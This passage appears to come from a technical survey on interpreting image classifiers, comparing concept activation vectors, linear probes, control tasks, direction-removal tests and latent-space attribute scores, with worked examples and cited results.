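
Even a near-perfect imitation would not prove that the named attributes matter. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced named concepts with random mixtures of a network's activations. A classifier trained on these mixtures was about as accurate as one trained on the same number of named concepts, because enough random mixtures let it reconstruct the original activations. In another test, on synthetic shapes, a model learned its concepts from images that looked very different from those it later classified. It classified every image correctly, but accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers replaced its trained final layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes,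 because that layer had learned to compensate for badly measured concepts. ELUDE is partly protected against this because yes-or-no labels from people can carry little hidden information.

### Concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which do use the inside of the classifier. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher runs the classifier on some striped images and some random ones and records the activations r in one layer. A linear model then learns to separate the two groups, and the vector v_a is its coefficient vector, scaled to length 1. If F is the part of the network that turns r into the output for a class, the sensitivity of that output to the concept is

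S_a(x) = v_a·∇F(r)

Kim and colleagues measure the slope of the output as the activations move towards "striped", then report the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which the slope is positive.

The chain rule connects this sensitivity to the slope β_a·∇f(G(z)) behind the attribute scores. A small step of the code along β_a moves the activations along Jβ_a, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the code. So

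β_a·∇f(G(z)) = (Jβ_a)·∇F(r)

The slope in latent space is therefore also a slope in the classifier's activations, but along a direction that changes from image to image and need not match v_a. It measures how the output changes when the code moves, but it does not show whether any fixed pattern in the activations represents the attribute.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in images with captions, some of which were wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, the researchers measured its accuracy on images without captions. The concept scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy. When 50 people saw heat maps for some of the same networks, they identified the more important concept 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

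Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, used regression concept vectors for continuous measurements, such as the area of cell nuclei. The method fits a linear or Ridge regression from activations to the measurement, scales the coefficients to length 1, and uses the same sensitivity formula. Graziani and colleagues separate two quantities. R² measures how well the activations predict the measurement, while the sensitivity measures the influence of that direction on the output. They combine them as

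relevance = R² × (average sensitivity) / (standard deviation of the sensitivities)

and rescale the results so that the largest has size 1. In a classifier of breast tissue, one version of the regression predicted nuclear area and a texture measure from the deepest layer about equally well, with R² of 0.60 and 0.64. Their relevance was 0.10 and −1. The network's activations contained information about the size of the nuclei, but by this measure it had little influence on the diagnosis.

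Concept vectors can still give credit to the wrong attribute. In the earrings example, the fitted earrings model was 1.2z₁ + 0.8z₂, so it partly measured lipstick. In terms of network B's activations, the model is 1.0 times the first activation plus 0.2 times the second. Network B adds its activations, so the gradient of the log-odds is (1, 1). The sensitivity to "earrings" is therefore 1.2/1.02, or about 1.18, for every face, and the score would be 100% even though the network ignores earrings.

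Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the fit, typically 500 times, with different random images, and rejecting concepts whose scores don't consistently differ from 50%. This check wouldn't help here, because the correlation with lipstick would be present in every fit.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed how common this problem may be. They fitted linear models to the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, to obtain concept vectors for 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained a second model to recognise images that the first had wrongly labelled as containing it. None of the second model's positive examples contained the object, but it still identified the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first model. The two models' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. A vector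 for "car", for instance, responded partly to roads and vegetation.

Their other results are more favourable. Moving the activations along the vector for "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. The vector therefore captured something about dogs that the network uses, though the effect varied by layer and was not clear in several late ones.

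### When the classifier is linear in the latent code

The gap between the latent code and the classifier mostly disappears if the classifier is itself a linear model of the code. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) built medical classifiers this way in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*. They trained a diffusion autoencoder on unlabelled scans and fitted a linear classifier to its 512-number codes. The classifier's decision for a code z depends only on n·z + b, so the coefficient vector n is the decision rule and no stand-in model is needed. To make a counterfactual, they move the code along n to the same distance on the other side of the decision boundary, which is a version of the single-step search described earlier.

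The transparent linear classifier detected fractured vertebrae almost as well as a conventional network trained end to end, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.98. The linear approach did worse at grading the severity of the fractures.

The vector n still has 512 unnamed numbers. Atad and colleagues interpreted it by looking at the pictures. When they moved a vertebra's code far in the "healthy" direction, part of a lung appeared beside the vertebra. Fractures are less common in the upper spine, near the lungs, so the classifier had apparently learned to use the vertebra's position as a clue. In brain scans, clinicians noticed that counterfactuals changed the apparent size of the brain, which suggested a bias related to where the scan sliced the brain.

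Attribute models could help describe such a vector in words, but the description would be subject to their usual errors. If n = (2, 0) in the earrings example, the classifier gives earrings no weight, but moving along n still changes the earrings model's prediction. The description can therefore be misleading even when the decision rule is fully known. The rule also covers only the last step of the computation, because the encoder that turns a scan into a code is a deep network whose workings are hidden.

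### Information that a network holds but does not use

The main objection to inferring a network's reasoning from linear models, often called probes in this setting, is that a probe can find information the network never uses. In Network B, for example, a probe could recover z₂ exactly from the activations, even though their sum does not depend on z₂.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same thing in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each one. An additional classification token collects information from the patches and supplies the final answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from individual tokens. They also copied tokens from the network's run on one image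 into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

| Token | How well a probe reads the count | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Object, final layers | above 90% accuracy | no |
| Classification, middle layers | above 90% accuracy | no |

Copying the classification token changed the answer only in the final layers. The architecture partly explains the result for object tokens in those layers, since the answer comes from the classification token and an object token has little remaining computation through which to affect it. The middle layers are more interesting because the network was using information there that the probes could barely read. This was one network with very simple pictures, but it shows that probes can overstate or understate how much a network uses a piece of information.

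Larger models give further examples. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about videos but fail to report which way an object moved. A probe recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the part of the model that processes the images, so the information was available but the rest of the model failed to use it. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a plane in a diffusion model's activations that encodes the viewing direction. Later layers got much of their information about this direction through the plane. Yet when the researchers altered it to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees, the generated view moved by at most 7 degrees, while shadows and surface textures changed.

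The objection applies even more strongly to attribute models, because the latent code belongs to a different network. If a logistic regression predicts lipstick from the code with high accuracy, this shows that the generative model encodes lipstick, but the classifier under study may not encode it at all.

### Control labels and removed directions

One precaution against reading too much into a probe is to train a second one on random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this control for language models. Each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure as

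selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For faces, one could give each celebrity a random label and test the probe on other photographs of the same people. With only a few hundred people, a probe with 512 coefficients might predict these labels well by recognising faces, which would make its accuracy on lipstick less impressive.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and is nothing like the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read from an untrained network, so accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A control task also can't reveal that a lipstick probe really measures makeup, because its random labels aren't correlated with makeup. High selectivity shows only that the activations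 contain the information.

To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers remove it and let the network continue. If w is the probe's vector, scaled to length 1, the activations r become

r' = r − (r·w)w

which leaves nothing along w. They then compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

When an experiment removes a probe's direction from a model, it matters which effect is measured. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), removing a probe's direction from a vision transformer raised the error in estimated depth by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But the depth estimates came from the probe itself, which would naturally do worse without its direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) instead measures a language model's own behaviour, which changed on 18.1% of statements when a probe's direction was removed. This is better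 evidence that the model uses the direction, and it shows that probes sometimes do find information that affects a model's behaviour.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) found that, in sequence models, removing the probe's direction harmed performance more than removing any of 200 control directions, but a newly fitted probe could still find the information elsewhere in the activations. So if removing one direction has no effect, the network may be using another copy of the same information.

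This test also gives the wrong result when a direction mixes two attributes. In network B, the direction (1, −1) encodes only z₂. Removing it leaves both activations equal to z₁ and the output unchanged, which is the right result for earrings. But the probe fitted to the correlated labels has the direction (1, 0.2). For the face with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, removing that direction lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.65, so the network appears to use earrings.

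### The case for attribute scores

Computing attribute scores doesn't require choosing a layer or recording activations, because the search uses only the classifier's output and its gradient. Every score refers to the same latent space, so researchers can also compare classifiers of different designs. Concept vectors are harder to compare across classifiers because two networks may have different numbers of layers and activations of different sizes.

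The scores also use words people already understand. The heat-map experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests this could be an advantage, although nobody seems to have run the same kind of test with attribute scores.

For many practical purposes, a developer only needs to know that the output depends on an attribute. Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a classifier that often makes mistakes on people who wear glasses. If the scores suggested that glasses affected the output, and edited images confirmed this, the developer could collect more training photographs of people with glasses without knowing how the network represents glasses.

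A researcher can also use the scores to decide where to look inside the network. A photograph and its counterfactual could be the pair in a copying experiment like Huang and Chang's. If lipstick has a high score, the researcher could train a lipstick probe on the classifier's activations, using images balanced for makeup and other correlated attributes. They could then copy only the component along the probe's vector from the counterfactual's activations into the photograph's. If this produced much of the change in the output, and copying components along random directions did not, that would be some evidence that the classifier uses an internal representation of lipstick.
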